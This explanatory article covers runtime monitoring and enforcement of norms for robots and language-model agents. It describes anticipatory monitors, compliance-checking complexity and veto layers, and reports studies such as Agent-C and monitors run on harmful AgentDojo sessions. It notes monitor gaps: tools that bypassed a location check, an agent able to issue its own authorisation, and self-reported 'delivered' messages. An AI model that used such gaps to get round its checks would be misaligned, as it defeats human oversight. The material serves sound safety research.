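Under these verdicts, the robot's failure to make the wheelchair trip counts as a violation only once the robot goes out of service, which could be ten years after the request.

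### Reporting a violation before the deadline

An *anticipatory* monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation of the run can avoid it. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a number that has to rise at every step and has to equal 2 at some step. If the number is 0 and then 3, it can no longer reach 2 without falling, so the monitor reports a violation even though the number has risen at every step so far and the run is not over.

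The same reasoning applies to a late robot. Suppose it must deliver medicine to a ward within 30 minutes of the request, and the drive from the pharmacy takes at least 10 minutes. If the robot leaves the pharmacy at minute 20, it can just meet the deadline. If it is still there at minute 21, it will be late, so an anticipatory monitor reports the violation then, nine minutes before an ordinary monitor would. The ward can use those nine minutes to find the medicine elsewhere.

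The monitor can do this only if the designer includes the fact about driving in the formula. Otherwise every continuation counts as possible, including one in which the robot is at the pharmacy at minute 29 and on the ward at minute 30. An anticipatory verdict also comes later than a sensible warning would. If trips sometimes take 20 minutes, the latest safe start is minute 10, but from minute 11 to minute 20 a robot that has not left might still arrive on time, so the obligation is still pending.

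There are two ways to build such a monitor. The usual one translates the formula into an automaton in advance and labels each state with one of the four verdicts. While the agent runs, the monitor only has to follow the automaton's transitions. But the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The other method, *progression*, rewrites the formula after every step into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Take "always stay outside the operating area, and eventually deliver", or G outside ∧ F delivered:

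| What happens in this step | What remains |
|---|---|
| the robot is outside and has not delivered | G outside ∧ F delivered |
| the robot is outside and delivers | G outside |
| the robot is inside | false |

After each step, a solver checks whether any continuation satisfies what remains of the obligation. If none does, the violation is permanent. Progression needs no preparation but requires more computation at each step.

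Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on 3,637 pairs of a formula and a recorded run, taken from real business processes. Each formula combined many rules about the process. A method failed if it did not process the whole run within 180 seconds.

| Method | Pairs completed | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| automaton (the tool Spot) | 2,621 | 0.01 s | 2.11 s |
| progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s | 2.71 s |
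| both in parallel, switching to the automaton once it is ready | 3,577 | 0.11 s | 4.42 s |

The times cover only successful runs, so solving more of the hard cases raises a method's average. The automaton is the better choice for a short rulebook that the monitor will use thousands of times. When the automaton fails, it almost always fails during construction, before it has read any events.

Progression did even better on formulas with arithmetic, such as the example with d and t. It completed 32 of 36 test cases, while the automaton completed 19, and it was faster on every case that both completed. No method can always give an answer for such formulas, because the general problem is undecidable. Progression always finishes if the formula only compares values with each other or with constants, as in "the box is warmer than a minute ago". "At most 1 less than before" also involves subtraction,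 so a designer who wants a guarantee should count the minutes with a finite clock instead.

The monitor can also use progression to produce a separate verdict for each norm, so the hospital can see which norm the robot broke. It should still check the norms together, because a robot may be able to meet either of two deadlines but not both.

### Checking every possible run in advance

A hospital can also check a procedure before anyone carries it out. It describes the procedure as a set of tasks, some in a fixed order, some in parallel and some as alternatives, and notes which facts each task makes true or false. It then checks whether *every* possible run complies.

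*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a method that answers this in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. It handles any number of obligations to achieve or maintain something, each with a trigger and a deadline. The procedure being checked must have no loops, and each trigger, requirement and deadline must be a single fact or its negation, such as "the medicine is on the ward".

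Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest showed in *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2022) that checking whether a procedure complies becomes *coNP-complete* if the requirement can be a formula that combines several facts, even for a single obligation that is always in force. One run that violates the obligation proves that the procedure does not comply. But no known method confirms compliance quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

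The proof uses a formula about, say, 30 facts and a procedure that makes 30 choices in a row, each making one fact true or false. The obligation is to keep the formula true throughout. The procedure has 2³⁰ possible runs, more than a billion, and all of them comply if and only if the formula is true whatever the facts are. Deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem.

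The difficulty of checking obligations depends on whether they concern single facts or formulas, not on how many there are or on their triggers and deadlines. For a single fact, a program only has to find the tasks that make it true or false and see where they can fall between trigger and deadline. For a formula, there may be no single task that causes a violation. Suppose the hospital forbids keeping morphine on an unlocked ward while the nurse is away. Delivering the morphine, unlocking the ward and sending the nurse on a break don't break the rule individually, but they do together, so the program has to consider how earlier choices combine.

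This is a worst case, and a procedure with only a few choices is still easy to check. It also doesn't affect an ordinary monitor, which reads one run and can evaluate the formula in each state. A planner, however, often has to determine whether *at least one* run complies. With several obligations, that problem is NP-complete even if they contain only single facts and are always in force.

Both papers avoid pending obligations by assuming that the last task of every procedure triggers every deadline, so a hospital that relies on such a check should make sure its procedures end.

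### What a veto cannot do

A monitor that only reports violations cannot prevent them. Many systems therefore place a layer between the agent and the world that checks each proposed action and refuses those that would break a norm. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a mechanism that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The layer can refuse to let the robot enter the operating area, but if the robot stays in its dock, it proposes no action for the layer to refuse.

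"Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property, since a finite record can prove a violation. But a layer that can only veto the robot's actions can't enforce it, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes without a delivery, and vetoing actions doesn't stop the clock. If the robot hasn't delivered by minute 29, halting it then only makes the violation certain.

The layer must therefore be able to start actions as well as refuse them. Suppose again that a trip takes up to 20 minutes. A porter needs up to 3 minutes to answer a call and 12 minutes to bring the medicine.

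| Minute | If the medicine has not left the pharmacy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | remind the robot's planner | the planner ignores the reminder |
| 10 | start the trip, overriding the planner | the robot has broken down |
| 15 | call a porter | no porter is free |
| 30 | record the violation and warn the ward | |

The robot can safely start no later than minute 10, and the porter no later than minute 15. If the porter were slower than the robot, the layer would have to call the porter first. The fallback also has to obey the other norms, or it may take the shortcut through the operating area.

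A veto can also *cause* a missed duty. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulated an agent that organises medical evacuations and sends casualties' records to medical facilities. Their layer tries each action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. In the main experiment, a simple planner ran for 400 episodes without knowing the rules for sharing records.

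| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes in which the record arrived | 100% | 85% |

The layer refused at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of them, the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record, because each refusal came with a reason. If the destination was wrong, the planner tried the next facility. If an authorisation was missing, it requested one. In the other 60 episodes, no permitted facility was reachable. The refusals were correct under the rules, but the record did not arrive, so a hospital would need a person to take over.

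The experiments also exposed two weaknesses in the layer itself. Three of the tools that could place a record somewhere bypassed the location check, so a forbidden result was possible without any refusal. The agent could also issue the authorisation it was supposed to get from somebody else. The researchers corrected both, the second by recording who performs each action. The same precaution applies to the delivery robot. If its own message "delivered" is enough for the verdict "met", a faulty robot that never leaves the pharmacy can be judged to have met every deadline, so a nurse should confirm receipt.

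### Rules for agents built on language models

Language models now work as agents that look up records, send messages and make payments by calling software tools. Companies often give them their rules in plain language and hope that they follow them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that enforces such rules while the model is writing a tool call:

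1. The model proposes a call, such as opening a customer's order.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of the session, and a solver checks whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules.
4. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.

Rules can take several forms. A "before" rule requires an earlier call; for example, an agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. An "after" rule requires a later call; for example, an agent that opens a file must later close it.

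Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C with models from 2025 on 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. A session conforms if the agent breaks no rule, and a task counts as completed only if its session also conforms.

| Model and setting | Conforms, without Agent-C | Conforms, with Agent-C | Completed, without | Completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
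| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Enforcement reduced the number of completed tasks in the evacuation study but not here, presumably because the model usually had a permitted alternative. With enforcement, tasks using Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

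"After" rules impose duties whose only deadline is the end of the session. An agent that has opened a file, for example, can make any number of other calls before closing it. If the model tries to finish while a duty is open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Agent-C therefore detects the unmet duty but does not perform it, and its guarantee covers only sessions that end without such an error. A designer could instead send the model back to perform the duty.

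Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked rules on recorded sessions without running any agent. They wrote five general obligations, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or operating a device. Under the formula for deletion, at every moment and for every object, if the agent deletes the object, someone must have approved the deletion earlier.

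| Recorded sessions | Share in which the monitor reported a violation |
|---|---|
| harmful sessions, collection STAC | 71.8% |
| harmful sessions, collection AgentDojo | 70.1% |
| harmless sessions, AgentDojo | 29.3% |

The last figure is too high for automatic blocking. If 10 sessions in 1,000 were harmful, the monitor would flag 7 of them and about 290 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 42 would be justified.

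The false alarms come from the sessions rather than the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions contains an approval, because the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The condition "someone has approved this before" is therefore never true, and the monitor flags every risky action, just as a list of forbidden verbs would. In τ-bench, the source of Agent-C's tasks, users do reply to the agent, and in 52.5 per cent of the sessions they give permission before the agent changes anything.

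More specific conditions helped where the records supported them. For bank transfers, the researchers replaced "someone has approved this" with "the recipient already appears in the account's history". False alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless sessions, but the monitor also flagged fewer harmful sessions, 70 per cent instead of 79. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking sessions with one model, but across 700 sessions with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

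### Preconditions and deadlines

All five general obligations and the condition on bank transfers are preconditions. They require certain things to have happened before the agent acts, but they don't require it to act. Most of the other rules in these studies are also preconditions.

| Study | Preconditions and prohibitions | Duties to act by a certain time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | identify the customer before opening an order, refund only to the original means of payment or a gift card, get the customer's confirmation first | none in these examples, and "after" rules have no time limit |
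| recorded sessions | the five general obligations, and the conditions on recipients of money and email | none |
| medical evacuation | all four rules about time and order | none |

Some of the rules in the study of recorded sessions mention a length of time. One requires consent within the 24 hours before data leave the system, and another limits how often an agent may operate a device in 6 hours. Both cover a period before an action. The researchers had to write their own logs to test these rules, because none of the three collections they examined records the time of any event.

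In the evacuation study, urgent casualties are to be evacuated within the hour, which is close to a deadline. But the formal version requires only that the casualty report be at most an hour old when an aircraft launches for an urgent casualty.

| What happens after the report | "Evacuate within the hour" | The formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| launch at minute 30, evacuation complete at minute 50 | met | no violation |
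| launch at minute 55, evacuation complete at minute 75 | violated at minute 60 | no violation |
| no launch | violated at minute 60 | no violation |
| attempted launch at minute 70 | violated at minute 60 | the layer refuses the launch |

In the last row, enforcement makes things worse. The casualty was going to leave late and now does not leave at all unless somebody files a new report. An unmet duty to evacuate should persist after the hour, as the duty to give a painkiller does when the painkiller is late, but a precondition creates no duty that could persist. Kekatos and colleagues state that none of their rules concerns the future. Because the rules refer only to the past and the present, no verdict changes as the run continues. The researchers acknowledge a drawback of this design, which is that their system cannot express duties such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

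Even a backward-looking time limit needs a monitor that can measure time. The researchers ran their rules about time and order on two existing monitors. MonPoly, which handles time limits, found all six violations in the evacuation test runs. DejaVu, which in its basic form handles only the order of events, found five. It missed the late launch because the events were in the right order.

The high conformance figures therefore show that software can keep a language-model agent from acting too early or without permission, but not that such agents act on time. An agent that never called a tool would satisfy every precondition in the table, and its failure would show up only in the count of completed tasks.

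Testing deadlines requires different records. Each event needs a timestamp, which takes little storage and is one of twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues want future collections to record. The task must also create a duty early that falls due much later, with other work in between. For example, an agent might learn at step 5 that it owes a customer a written answer by step 200, and then receive forty unrelated requests. The recording must continue past step 200 so that the monitor can distinguish a late answer from a missing one. Running the test once with an agent that does nothing is a useful check, because that agent should fail.
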